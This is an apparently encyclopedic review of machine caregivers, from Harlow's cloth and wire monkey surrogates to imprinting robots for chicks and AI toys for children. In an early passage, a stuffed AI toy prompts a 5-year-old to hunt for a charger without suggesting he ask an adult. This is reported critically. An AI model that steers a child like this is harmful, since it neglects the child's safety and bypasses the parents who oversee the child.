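# Machine caregivers and social learning in young animals and children

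## What does a caregiver provide, and which parts can a machine take over?

A machine caregiver is any device that takes over part of what a parent, tutor or companion does for a young animal or child. Researchers have built such devices since the 1950s, mostly to find out what the young need from their elders. Infant monkeys have grown up clinging to cloth-covered cylinders, and quail chicks have lived beside heated robots. Some young songbirds have learned their songs from loudspeakers, while others have failed to. The machine caregivers now reaching children are consumer products. Many run on conversational AI, which is software that holds a spoken or written conversation and is now usually built on a large language model. An AI toy is a doll, plush toy or small robot with such software inside. An AI companion is a conversational AI that people use as a friend, confidant or partner.

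*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes a stuffed AI toy in one family's home. Two children, aged 5 and 6, named it Gremmy, tied a bow around one ear and tucked it into a doll's bed. Days later, one of them mentioned something she had learned from it. When its battery ran down, the toy played a spoken prompt that sent the 5-year-old searching the house for a charger and didn't suggest that he ask an adult. A parent might have taught the same fact, but would also have fetched the charger instead of leaving the child to find it.

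### Learning a song and learning to be a bird

Social learning is learning that depends on watching, hearing or interacting with another individual. In a 1994 review whose definition is still widely used, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes also counted learning from another animal's products. A bird that copies a song from a recording, with no other bird present, therefore learns socially. Heyes called all other learning "asocial learning". She thought the older term, "individual learning", was confusing because it is always individuals who learn.

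Social learning can teach the young something specific, such as a song, a word or a skill. It can also make them competent members of their species, able to play, court, back down from a fight, make friends and raise young. Experiments on brown-headed cowbirds show why success at learning something specific is not evidence of this broader competence, though people often treat it that way.

Female cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, so young cowbirds are raised by other birds and must learn from the flock they join later. In *Facultative development of courtship and communication in juvenile male cowbirds (Molothrus ater)*, White, King and West (2002) kept young males in two large outdoor aviaries from September through their first breeding season. Both aviaries also held females, but only one held adult males. Recordings of songs from the young males that grew up without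 adult males drew more copulatory responses from females than recordings from the other group.

These males did differ in their social behavior. *Social Traditions and the Maintenance and Loss of Geographic Variation* (Freeberg and White, 2006) reports that they seldom countersang, the cowbird habit of trading songs with a rival at very close range, and that they flew off when another male sang at them. They did not fight or guard a mate, and they mated with several females, while males in the other group mostly kept to one. When White and colleagues put the two groups together, these males won as many copulations as their rivals. Even so, anyone who had tested only their songs would have missed these social differences and concluded that young cowbirds gain nothing from adult males.

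A later experiment in the same review compared young males that lived in a flock with others that could only watch and listen to one. The first group spent a month of the autumn in a flock of 60 birds, and the second lived next door. The adults gave them very little to imitate. Over October and November, 23 adult males produced 54 countersinging songs in total, a number one male might reach in a single spring morning. Yet in the breeding season the males that had lived in the flock countersang, fought and guarded their mates, while the onlookers did little of this and again had the better songs. So the young birds probably did not copy the behaviour. Freeberg and White suggest that they learned from the adults to stay put when another male sings, and that this led to longer encounters in which the other behaviours developed, though they say the mechanism is still speculative.

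Biologists call this second outcome social competence. La Loggia, Wilson and Taborsky (2024), in *Early social complexity influences social behaviour but not social trajectories*, define it as the ability to optimise social behaviour according to the available social information. They studied an African cichlid fish in which helpers assist a breeding pair, and raised the young for 60 days with either three adults or ten. After two more months with only siblings, each fish met a larger intruder. Fish from the bigger groups submitted sooner and more often when attacked, which is a sensible response for a small fish. In earlier experiments with the same species, fish raised without adults handled dominant fish even worse, and the dominant fish were less likely to tolerate them.

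### What a caregiver supplies

Some of what a caregiver gives is physical. In the 1980s Myron Hofer took mother rats away from their pups and then put back one element of the mother at a time: her milk, her warmth, her smell, her movements. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review of research on early deprivation, reports that each element regulated the pup's physiology. According to *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma* (Graf, Zanca and colleagues, 2022), the mother's touch controls the pup's growth hormone, and the rhythm of her milk delivery controls its sleeping and waking. Hofer called these effects "hidden regulators" because they aren't apparent from watching the nest.

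Feeding a young animal milk does not replace its mother's touch. In *Early-life maternal care is required for the typical development of calming responses*, a 2026 study, researchers fed mouse pups milk on a schedule for two weeks, with no mother to lick them. The pups survived and gained weight, but stroking their backs did not make them drowsy or dampen their stress, as it does in pups raised by a mother.

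The right stimulation may not be enough if it comes from the wrong source. Graf and colleagues note that a parent soothes a crying child better than a stranger who makes similar comforting movements, and that rat pups that ignored a neutral new smell responded to their mother's. The infant learns to value a particular individual's touch and smell, which then work better than the sensations alone would. An engineer can build warmth into a machine, but the infant has to learn to value the machine's touch and smell by interacting with it.

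Other parts of care give the young information. By moving, a caregiver leads them to food and away from danger. It also responds to what they do and attends to the same objects. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a training programme in which parents of 12-month-olds practised noticing what interested the child and talking about it. In poorer families, the children's vocabularies then grew faster. A caregiver also offers a model to copy. A tutor is the individual, recording or machine whose song, word or skill the learner may copy.

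Caregivers also correct children, which in human families includes saying no. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, points out that a good parent often refuses what a child asks for or steps between the child and a danger. Software that works out what a user wants and helps them get it would not do this by default, and would help a compulsive gambler gamble. Christian adds that care for children aims to make itself unnecessary. In the psychologist Nim Tottenham's phrase, "initial dependence gives rise to independence". On this view, a machine that meets a child's every need but leaves the child no better able to manage alone fails to provide much of what a caregiver should.

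Last, a caregiver has needs of its own. Shah and Murphy-Reuter take up Dana Suskind's argument in *Human Raised* that children learn empathy and how to mend a quarrel by dealing with people who get tired, misunderstand them and have feelings to hurt. An AI toy never needs comforting. The argument is plausible, but it rests on general developmental science rather than trials with AI toys. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI and found that only about 5 percent of the work looked at relationships and attachment.

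### Contingency and the yoked control

A caregiver's timely response is part of contingency, which means responding to what the learner has just done, in both timing and content. For example, a father hears "ba", looks where the baby is looking and at once answers "ball". Child-development specialists often call this exchange "serve and return". Television does not provide it, because neither the timing nor the content of a broadcast depends on what the child does.

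The effect of contingency is hard to isolate because a responsive caregiver usually also provides more stimulation overall, such as smiles and speech. Experimenters therefore use a yoked control, a learner who receives exactly the stimulation that another learner triggered. Both learners receive the same amount, but only one triggers it through their own behaviour.

*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes a well-known experiment of this kind, which Michael Goldstein and the cowbird researchers King and West published in 2003. Mothers played with their 8-month-old infants, with 15 pairs in each group according to the news outlet KSL. After a ten-minute baseline, every mother spent ten minutes occasionally smiling and moving closer without speaking. Half of the mothers did this just after their infant made a sound, and the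 other half did it at times unconnected with their infant's sounds. Infants whose mothers responded to their sounds babbled more and made more advanced sounds. The infants had no speech to imitate, so the timing of their mothers' responses was enough to change their babbling. In a follow-up with 9.5-month-olds, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), the mothers spoke, and infants picked up the sound patterns of that speech when it came in response to their babbling.

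A machine can respond promptly to an infant's voice without the mother. For *Did I just do that?* (2021), Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues wrote a tablet app that draws a moving coloured shape within 160 milliseconds of an infant's voice and enlarges it as the voice gets louder. Thirty infants aged about six and a half months used it for five minutes, while thirty yoked controls watched a replay of shapes that another baby had set off. In the first group, 83 percent vocalised more in the second half of the session than in the first, against 47 percent of the controls. But the total number of sounds did not differ between the groups, and the researchers chose the half-by-half comparison after looking at some of their data. The results suggest that infants can detect that a machine is answering them, but do not establish that such a machine teaches them to speak. The psychologist Patricia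 Kuhl's "social gating" hypothesis holds that social interaction switches on or amplifies early language learning.

### How much machines supply

Machine caregivers fall into a rough order by how much of this care they can offer, from left to right below.

| Part of care | Inert surrogate | Recording | Moving device | Robot that responds | Conversational AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth and touch | Yes, if soft or heated | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only inside a toy or robot |
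| Movement | No | On a screen | Yes | Yes | Only inside a robot |
| Food | With a bottle attached | No | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Timely response | No | No | No | Yes, within a small repertoire | Yes, in words |
| Shared attention | No | No | No | Some, if it can turn or point | In talk; to objects only with a camera |
| Model to copy | No | Yes | Of movement only | Yes | Yes, of speech |
| Correction | No | No | No | If programmed | Yes, if designed to |
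| Needs of its own | No | No | No | No | No, though it can imitate them |

An inert surrogate is an object given to a young animal in place of its mother. It offers little beyond something to hold, but infant monkeys quickly become attached to it and usually prefer cloth surrogates to wire ones, according to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*. A recording also provides a model to imitate. Young songbirds can learn from a loudspeaker, but *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* cites several studies in which they learned better with a live tutor or with equipment that interacted with them. A moving device suits chicks especially well. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* names movement and sound as the features that most effectively draw a chick towards an object.

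Machines later in the order can lack things that simpler ones provide. A chatbot on a phone converses better than every earlier device but is less comforting to touch than a cylinder wrapped in towelling. The bottom row is the same for every machine.

### Sensitive periods, imprinting and attachment

The timing of an experience can matter as much as its content. A sensitive period is a span of early life in which a given experience has its largest effect. For example, a young male zebra finch learns to reproduce an adult's song during a limited period of its youth, and *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* notes that it learns better during that period from a tutor who is physically present than from recordings.

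Imprinting is the rapid early learning by which chicks and similar birds come to follow and prefer a particular object or individual. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, the young bird first follows something conspicuous, then learns its features, and then narrows its social preferences to that thing. *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* reports that a few minutes with a moving object can be enough for a duckling to imprint. This strong form of social learning does not require the object to reward the bird or react to it.

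Attachment is a lasting bond in which the young seek one particular caregiver for safety and comfort. In its best-known test, Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation, a parent repeatedly leaves a small child in an unfamiliar room and returns, and most parents can then calm the child. But the bond does not depend on good treatment. Graf and colleagues list chicks that follow an imprinting object despite maltreatment, puppies that seek out a person who has given them shocks, and infant monkeys that stay attached to a surrogate or mother that hurts them. A child's devotion to a toy is therefore poor evidence that the toy is good for the child.

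### The chick that walks and the infant that cannot

Chickens, ducks and quail are precocial, meaning their young hatch fairly mature, can walk, and mostly feed themselves. Altricial young cannot move about at first and need an adult to warm and feed them. *The importance of the altricial* (Scheiber, Weiß and colleagues, 2017) describes a continuum between the two, with megapodes, which are wholly independent on hatching, at the precocial end. Nearly nine in ten bird species are altricial, including songbirds and parrots. Newborn mice are an extreme case among mammals. They are blind and deaf and quickly lose heat, and *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* adds that a mother must lick their bellies to stimulate digestion. Human infants have working senses, but they too depend completely on others.

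A chick and a helpless infant need different things first. A hen protects her chicks and leads them to food but does not feed them, so a chick's urgent need is to stay near the right individual. *Filial Imprinting* explains the chick's readiness to follow as protection against the dangers of being alone. A warm, moving object can meet much of this need. A helpless infant cannot follow anyone, and it depends on someone else's body for food, warmth and calming for months or years. A machine therefore has to replace far more of the care over a much longer period, which leaves more time for mistakes.

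Scheiber and colleagues found long-term bonds, mutual support and social learning in precocial greylag geese as well as in altricial species. They concluded that how developed the young are at birth probably plays only a minor part in how complex their social life becomes, so a chick that can feed itself on its first day may still have a great deal to learn from other chickens.

Most animal experiments with machine caregivers replaced the parent or tutor with a machine. The children who played with Gremmy still had their parents, as do most children who use AI. For them, the more likely danger is displacement, where a machine takes up time or interaction they would otherwise have with people. The machine may also add something that nobody at home was providing. It is unclear how far findings from animals that had only a machine apply to children who have both, and the answer may differ between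 learning a word and learning to make a friend.

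## What happened to monkeys raised by artificial mothers?

In the best-known experiments on artificial mothers, Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, used monkeys he had taken from their mothers within hours of birth. Livingstone, of Harvard Medical School, explains that Harlow began separating newborns to reduce disease in his monkey colony. His staff bottle-fed the infants and laid folded gauze diapers on the floors of their cages. The infants clung to the diapers and threw tantrums when staff took them away for washing.

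Most psychologists of the time thought that an infant loves its mother because it learns to associate her with relief from hunger. But Harlow's infant monkeys had become attached to cloth diapers, which gave them no food. He set out to compare two things a nursing mother provides, milk and something soft to hold.

### Cloth, wire and milk

*The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood padded with sponge rubber and covered in terry cloth, and the other was bare wire mesh. Both gave off heat and could hold a nursing bottle. Eight newborn rhesus monkeys lived in separate cages, each with access to both artificial mothers. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one. If feeding creates an infant's bond with its mother, each monkey should have preferred the one that fed it.

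Both groups spent far more time on the cloth surrogate than on the wire one. The wire-fed infants stayed on the wire only long enough to feed and increasingly turned to the cloth as they grew older, the opposite of what the feeding theory predicts. Four other monkeys, which had no surrogate until they were about eight months old, settled at roughly nine hours a day on the cloth and less than an hour and a half on the wire. Harlow said their cloth time was about half that of the infants raised with both surrogates, which implies that those infants spent around 18 hours a day on the cloth.

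*Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, a 2022 review, repeats a common version of the story in which only the wire mother gave milk. That version would still be evidence against the feeding theory, but it leaves out the infants that were fed by the cloth mother. They behaved much like infants whose cloth mother gave no milk, which shows how little feeding added.

The cloth surrogate gave infants what Harlow called "contact comfort", the immediate comfort of clinging to something soft. He had built the two surrogates to differ in little besides this comfort. Neither moved or responded to anything the infant did.

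The infants may have clung to the cloth mother for hours only because it was the most comfortable place in the cage, so Harlow tested their attachment by frightening them. *Love in Infant Monkeys*, his 1959 article for *Scientific American*, describes a mechanical teddy bear that moved forward beating a drum. Infants fled to the cloth mother regardless of which surrogate fed them. A few ran to the wire mother first but soon left it. After rubbing themselves against the cloth, the infants turned to look at the bear, and some approached it.

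Harlow also placed infants for three minutes at a time in an unfamiliar room with objects such as a doorknob and a crumpled piece of paper. If the cloth mother was there, they clutched it and then went back and forth between it and the objects. If it was missing, they often froze in a crouch or ran about screaming. The first four infants tested had distress scores half as high when the cloth mother was present. Infants were no calmer with the wire mother than with no mother, even if they had been raised with only a wire mother. Infants raised that way were the most distressed of all.

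These tests are better evidence of attachment than hours of contact are. When Harlow gave infants both a padded crib and a cloth mother, they spent more time on the crib, probably because the mother's surface was too steep for comfortable sleep. But in the strange room, they preferred the mother.

Other properties had smaller or less certain effects. All the infants preferred a rocking cloth mother to a stationary one, though the margin varied from day to day. Heating the cloth made no clear difference, but Harlow warned that his laboratory was always warm. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* recounts a later observation of a single monkey raised with a warm surrogate. The monkey became less affectionate and explored less when the researchers replaced the surrogate with a cold one, and recovered when they brought the warm one back.

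One infant monkey was born a month early, before a face had been designed for its surrogate mother, and spent 180 days with a surrogate whose head was a plain wooden ball. When Harlow later gave it cloth mothers with painted faces, it turned the heads around to the blank side each time he turned them back, and eventually began pulling the heads off. An infant can evidently become attached to features that no real mother has.

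Harlow concluded that infants loved a cloth surrogate as strongly as others loved a real mother, and drew as much security from it. But he had watched only two infants with their own mothers, and he said the question still needed a definitive test. The bond did last, since monkeys that lost their cloth mothers at about five and a half months still responded to them 18 months later.

### Adults that could not mate or mother

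How surrogate-raised infants would get on with other monkeys became clear only as the colony grew up. Sidowski and Lindsley report in *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that Harlow first raised forty infants in separate cages. They were free of disease but behaved bizarrely, and isolated infants could not breed when they matured. They say he built the surrogates partly to correct these problems.

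Monkeys that grew up alone with a cloth mother became attached to it but still turned into adults with abnormal social, sexual and maternal behaviour. Harlow had half-jokingly called the cloth mother superior to a live one, because it was available at all hours and never scolded or bit. These experiments can't show that the young monkeys needed a mother who sometimes refused them, because the monkeys had missed so much else.

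Harlow's group later studied isolation itself. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* distinguishes partial isolation, in which a monkey lives alone in a cage but can see, hear and smell others, from total isolation, in which it has no contact of any kind with them. Harlow mentions that the controls without surrogates in his first experiment could see and hear monkeys in neighbouring cages, so the surrogate-raised infants were probably in partial isolation too.

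Total isolation for the first six months of life severely harmed monkeys. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) reports that they did not start play or grooming with monkeys their own age, or respond when others started it. As adults, they showed abnormal sexual behavior, aggression and care of young. Isolation affected learning much less. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) reports that isolates matched normally raised monkeys on all but complex learning tasks. As with the cowbirds, a researcher who tested only a specific skill could have missed most of the damage.

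Females from these experiments usually would not mate, so the researchers impregnated several of them by other means and called them "motherless mothers". *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys* (Arling and Harlow, 1967) reports that females raised without mothers or early contact with peers were distinctly deficient in basic maternal behaviour. Harlow and Suomi reported that most motherless mothers ignored or abused their first infant, and that several killed it.

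The surviving infants kept clinging to their mothers' backs and trying to reach the breast for months, even as the mothers pushed them off. From about the fourth month, the infants that had gained close contact were punished less and had more access to the nipple than the infants of normal mothers. The mothers that had come to allow this contact were adequate or good mothers to their later young, while most of those that resisted for the whole six months also mistreated their next infants. The improvement was limited to mothering, and the recovered mothers still behaved inappropriately with males.

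### Surrogates that moved or responded

Monkeys raised alone often rock back and forth for long periods. William Mason, who had worked with Harlow in the 1950s, suspected that the stillness of their surroundings had something to do with this. *Effects of maternal mobility on development of rocking and other behaviors in rhesus monkeys* (Mason and Berkson, 1975) describes 19 infants raised with identically built surrogates. The surrogate stood still for ten of them and moved half of the time for the other nine.

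Nine of the ten infants with stationary surrogates became habitual rockers, and none of the nine with moving surrogates did. If movement had made no difference, all nine rockers would have ended up in the stationary group by chance only about once in 9,000 tries, so the small sample is less of a worry here than elsewhere in this work. The benefit was narrow, though, since the two groups did not differ in how much they clasped themselves or sucked. Infants that nobody carries seem to rock to replace the missing motion, while clasping and sucking seem to make up for something a moving cylinder can't supply.

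Infants also directed about ten times as much play at the moving surrogate as at the stationary one. A monkey can chase or dodge a moving object, so even a simple device is a little like a playmate. The surrogate did not have to respond to the infants' behavior to have these effects.

Brunelli, Blake and Willits later tried surrogates that responded to what the infants did (*Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*, 2014). They raised 12 rhesus infants at the California National Primate Research Center. Each spent its first month alone in an incubator with a small fleecy surrogate, then lived with another infant and two larger surrogates until the age of four months. For six of the infants, pressing a felt patch on the surrogate produced a vibrating heartbeat, and squeezing a pacifier played a recording of a friendly call from a monkey mother.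 The other six had surrogates that looked the same but did neither.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in any behaviour they measured. This is weak evidence against an effect of contingency. Wires came loose and batteries ran down, so the responsive surrogates often failed to respond, and a heartbeat is a minimal response even when it works. Every infant also had a live companion that reacted to it all day. Brunelli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which infants with some control over events became more confident and explored more. The surrogate study also had no yoked control. The infants with unresponsive surrogates felt no heartbeats at all, so even a clear difference could have come from the extra stimulation.

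Having a surrogate of either kind seemed to help. Infant monkeys raised with only a companion of the same age tend to cling to each other for so long that neither explores. Brunelli and colleagues compared their 12 infants with 10 that the nursery had raised in pairs the year before, with a small stuffed animal instead of a surrogate. The infants with surrogates clung in about 6 percent of the observation intervals, against 11 percent for the others, and foraged about three times as often. They also explored more, even excluding exploration of the surrogate. The comparison is loose, because the groups were raised in different years and observers watched the earlier one in shorter sessions, but it suggests that an inert object can improve the upbringing of an infant that also has a living companion.

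### Monkeys raised with dogs

Mason and his colleagues raised some rhesus monkeys individually with dogs and others with inanimate surrogates. Unlike a surrogate, a dog moves and plays of its own accord, reacts to the infant, and has needs of its own. No engineer of the period could have built these traits into a surrogate. But a dog can't show a monkey how monkeys behave, so the comparison let the researchers examine what a living partner adds when it is not a model to copy.

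Being raised with dogs rather than artificial mothers seems to have made monkeys more interested in the world. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, kept both groups in outdoor cages with complex and varied surroundings, so that neither lacked things to see. When the monkeys were shown coloured slides between the ages of 18 and 30 months, those raised with dogs looked more often and for longer, and reacted more to whether a picture was new or complex.

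Differences in problem solving were subtler. *Cognitive style* (Capitanio and Mason, 2000) reports four experiments over five years in which the two groups performed alike on most measures, but the dog-raised monkeys used consistent, identifiable strategies. The groups had already differed in their ability to engage in complex social interaction. Capitanio and Mason suggest that a living companion may encourage a style of thinking that helps with both social and other problems.

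One plausible explanation is that a dog, unlike a stationary surrogate, teaches an infant that its own actions have effects and that events are worth watching. But a dog also provides warmth, smell, noise and a lot of unpredictable motion, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the dog's responsiveness. A yoked control would have required a second dog to repeat the first one's behaviour exactly, regardless of what the infant did, and only a machine could do that.

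### Younger monkeys as therapists

Researchers also tried to undo the effects of isolation. They showed isolated monkeys slides of other monkeys, introduced them gradually to new surroundings, or gave them electric shocks for failing to approach others. None of this did much good. Harlow and Suomi describe isolated monkeys that met normal monkeys of their own age every day for eight months. The normal monkeys often attacked them. The isolated monkeys eventually began to play a little, but only with each other, and those isolated for a full year did not recover even that much.

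Cloth surrogates did slightly better. Harlow and Suomi put heated ones into the cages of four monkeys that had just spent six months in isolation. Within days the monkeys were holding on to them and spending less time rocking and clasping themselves. Two weeks later they housed the monkeys in pairs, and the monkeys began to play almost at once. But their play was clumsy and had not noticeably improved after six months. Harlow and Suomi proposed that the isolates learned to accept touch and feel secure with the surrogate, but could learn nothing more from it.

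A good partner therefore had to offer contact without attacking and be capable of more advanced social behaviour. Harlow and Suomi thought a normal infant of three or four months fitted this description almost perfectly, because it still clings to others and is just learning to play. They chose four three-month-old females as "therapists" for four males that had spent their first six months in total isolation. At first, each isolate met one therapist for two hours a day, three days a week. Later, pairs of isolates met pairs of therapists in a playroom.

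The isolates huddled in a corner, and the therapists went over and clung to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were returning attempts at play. In the larger playroom, both changes took about a month. By the age of one year, the isolates differed little from the therapists in how much they explored, moved about and played. The therapists began to clasp themselves slightly more, possibly a habit they had picked up from the isolates.

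Harlow and Suomi thought that imitation explained much of the recovery but not all. Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, whereas females mostly chase each other with little contact. The therapists played only in the female way, yet by the end the recovering males were playing mainly like males, which they can't have copied from the therapists. As with the young cowbirds, companions who didn't demonstrate the behaviour seem to have given them the chance to develop it.

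*Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a 2023 review, notes that a later study by Novak and Harlow achieved similar results with monkeys isolated for a whole year. The type of partner therefore seems decisive, because year-long isolates had gained nothing from monkeys of their own age. But the 1971 experiment had four animals in each group and no untreated isolates for comparison. Its recovered monkeys were also still too young to mate or raise infants, the areas in which isolates had failed most seriously.

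Adults recovered much less. Strongin and colleagues housed an 11-year-old female, who had spent her first nine months in total isolation, with an infant for 20 weeks. Her social behaviour rose from under 1 percent to about 17 percent of what observers recorded. She slept beside the infant, groomed it a little and treated an unfamiliar infant in much the same way. But she kept slapping and biting herself, and when the researchers moved her in with six other adult isolates, her social behaviour fell to zero for two weeks. She was still avoiding the others months later.

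She was only one animal, and her new companions were damaged too. *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity* (Missakian, 1972) reports that three severely disturbed adult males were placed in a group of rhesus monkeys, and two of them attacked themselves less and paced less. Surroundings may matter too. According to a note by the University of Oregon's Adoption History Project on an extract from Harlow's 1959 article, some disturbed monkeys began to play and groom each other after moving to a zoo, then relapsed when they returned to the laboratory.

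### Was it the surrogate or the solitude?

The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow’s Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* gives the usual reading of this work, that it demonstrated the primacy of the bond between parent and child and the importance of a mother's touch. The first experiments support part of this, since they show that softness did far more than milk to make an infant monkey attached to an object. But they compared one object with another, so we can learn little from them about what a live mother contributes beyond softness.

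The monkeys that became disturbed adults had grown up without mothers, playmates or other adults, so they don't prove, as is often assumed, that an artificial mother ruins a child. Testing whether the surrogate was to blame requires monkeys raised with both a surrogate and other monkeys.

Harlow and Suomi used four surrogate-raised monkeys as therapists for monkeys raised in isolation. The therapists were separated from their mothers at birth, spent a month in the nursery and then lived with simple cloth surrogates, as the disturbed monkeys in the earlier studies had. The main difference was that the therapists also spent two hours a day with other infants. Harlow and Suomi considered their development relatively normal, and measured the isolates' recovery against it. Much of the damage in the earlier studies therefore probably came from the absence of other monkeys. Sidowski and Lindsley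 also report that some of Harlow's data made contact between peers look more important than contact between mother and infant, and that he regarded childhood play as one of the main influences on normal sexual behaviour.

Two hours of play a day may be enough for a monkey to play normally at nine months, but that doesn't show that a mother is dispensable. It may not be enough for the monkey to cope well with fear or raise its own infant. Sidowski and Lindsley also report that real mothers were significantly better than surrogates at socialising their young. Brunelli and colleagues cite research in which infants with a surrogate and part-time companions were more likely to develop a phobia of an unfamiliar object. Infants raised only with peers startle more easily and are more aggressive, and a companion does little to calm them in a new place.

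The upbringing of a child with a family and an AI toy is more like that of the therapist monkeys than that of the isolates, but the resemblance is still distant because the therapists had no mother either.

### Objections to the work

Critics object first to the suffering, which was often the purpose of the experiments. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow open *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* (1975) by asking, "Can monkeys be made as mad as men?" *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* mentions devices known as the "pit of despair" and the "rape rack", and says such extreme methods would most likely be forbidden today. The 2023 orangutan review calls the isolation studies disturbing but draws on them for ideas about treating traumatised apes.

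A deeper objection is that monkeys' distress can teach us about children only if it resembles a child's distress, and the closer the resemblance, the harder it is to justify causing it. Harlow was relaxed about whether findings from monkeys applied to humans. Sidowski and Lindsley report his view that findings about humans generalised very nicely to monkeys, "if not vice versa", which is an awkward position for someone who isolated monkeys in order to understand people.

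In the work's defence, Harlow's surrogates helped to overturn the belief, held by many researchers in the 1950s, that a mother was necessary only for food and that too much closeness would hold a child back. Livingstone credits the surrogates alongside growing evidence about isolated children, which suggests that opinion was already starting to change. The defence is stronger for the cloth and wire mothers of 1958 than for the years of total isolation that followed. By then Harlow had seen that infants raised alone grew up disturbed, and much of the later work measured how severe the disturbance was.

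Researchers are unlikely to repeat the harshest of these experiments, so the samples will probably remain small. Milder forms of separation continued. In 2010, the California nursery in Brunelli and colleagues' study took in infants within a day of birth, some for biomedical projects that needed young animals. Such nurseries also raise infants whose mothers neglect them. The team saw no self-biting or other serious abnormality in the first five months of observation, though such habits often appear later. It recommended surrogates for such nurseries but said that even the most complex design could not replace a mother.

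## Can a machine mother chicks or rat pups?

People who raise infant monkeys without their mothers have to feed and handle them, which may itself affect how the monkeys develop. Chicks largely avoid this problem because they grow up almost unaided if they have food, water and a heater. For this reason, Pittet, Le Bot and colleagues (2014), in *Motherless quail mothers display impaired maternal behavior*, call precocial birds perfect models for studying the complete loss of a mother. A machine that raises rat pups has to do nearly everything, but experimenters can then add back touch, smell or company and observe the effect.

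### How a chick adopts a robot

In *Automated Analysis of Behavioural Variability and Filial Imprinting of Chicks (G. gallus)*, Gribovskiy, Mondada and colleagues (2015) used decades of imprinting experiments to choose features for a robot that domestic chicks would follow. Chicks respond to colour and pattern as well as movement. Red-orange and blue attract them most, and spots and stripes work better than plain surfaces. Chicks also come to prefer sounds they hear early. The robot looked nothing like a hen. It beeped and ran on tracks under a patterned plastic shell.

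The researchers began playing the beep while the chicks were still in the egg. After each chick hatched, they kept it alone in the dark so that it would not imprint on its siblings. Nine hours after it hatched, they put it in a small compartment with a clear front, and a robot moved back and forth about ten centimetres away. These sessions lasted three hours in all, with an hour's rest between them. Each chick then spent half an hour alone with a robot in an arena three metres square.

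The robot did not respond to the chicks. It drove in straight lines, bounced off the walls at random angles and pushed aside any chick in its way. Even so, 113 of the 205 chicks (55 percent) followed it in short bursts, stopping and then setting off again, or running to catch up if it had got far ahead. Occasionally a chick walked in front of it or circled it. Another 74 chicks (36 percent) mostly stayed where they were, and 18 (9 percent) kept away from the robot and ran along the walls. Gribovskiy and colleagues call the 74 "indifferent", but frightened chicks also freeze, so some of them may have been afraid.

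Even under conditions designed for imprinting, nearly half the chicks did not become attached to the robot. A better design might work on more of them, but Slonina notes in *Using RoboChick to Identify the Behavioral Features Promoting Social Interactions* that researchers have not yet worked out which features of a robot produce the strongest attachment.

Living in a group also seemed to affect chicks' interest in the robot. Gribovskiy and colleagues retested 42 chicks that had spent 20 days in groups of six. On average the chicks had lost some interest in the robot, and each chick's interest had moved towards its group's average. The researchers attributed this to social influence, and they may be right. But animals with extreme scores on one test usually score closer to the average on the next, so some of this convergence would have appeared even if the chicks had ignored each other.

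### Who the chick meets first

Following a robot is weak evidence that a chick is attached to it, because a cold chick will also follow a heater. Distress at separation is better evidence, and Jolly and colleagues (2016) used it to test quail chicks in *Animal-to-robot social attachment*. Two chicks lived with each mobile robot around the clock. Some met the robot on their first day, before meeting any other chick, while the rest met another chick first and the robot a day later.

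Over three days, the chicks that met the robot before another chick kept more closely to the robot's daily rhythm of feeding and resting. When the researchers took the robot away, these chicks gave many distress calls, even with the other chick beside them. The chicks that had met another chick first called only when they lost that chick. Apparently, spending one day with a live companion before meeting the robot was enough to stop it from becoming a source of security.

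Jolly and colleagues could not tell whether the chicks had taken the robot for a parent or a sibling. The difference could affect what a chick later learns, because a hen leads her chicks and a sibling doesn't.

### A warm robot that moves

De Margerie and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of a mobile robot on the spatial behaviour of quail chicks*, tested whether chicks learn to find their way around by following a robot. According to Zyga (2011), in *Robot influences behavioral development of quail chicks*, the researchers divided 24 quail chicks into six groups of four. Starting at 36 hours old, each group spent an hour a day for ten days with a robot, a heated cube on wheels with corridors underneath where the chicks could get warm. For three groups, the robot moved around the cage at random intervals, often with chicks following it. For the other three, the same robot was kept still.

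On day 13, when the chicks were back with their robots, those from the moving-robot groups were much more active and gave more distress calls. The next day, in a cage without robots, they were still more active, but the difference was no longer significant. The benefit was clearer in a detour test, in which each chick could see three unfamiliar chicks through a grid and had to walk around it to reach them. On day 14, the chicks from the moving-robot groups reached them almost twice as fast as the others. By day 20, the others had improved, and the difference was no longer significant.

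Since both robots gave heat, the early advantage probably came from movement. But there were only three groups for each robot, and chicks that live together influence one another, so the effective sample was smaller than 24. The other chicks may have caught up partly because they had taken the same test six days earlier. Zyga reports that the researchers expected better robots and longer contact to have stronger and more lasting effects, which is reasonable given that the chicks had spent only ten hours with a robot.

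These chicks had probably met each other before they met the robot. If so, Jolly and colleagues' result suggests that they may never have been attached to the robot. They followed it for its heat, which may have been enough to get them moving around and coping with changes in their surroundings.

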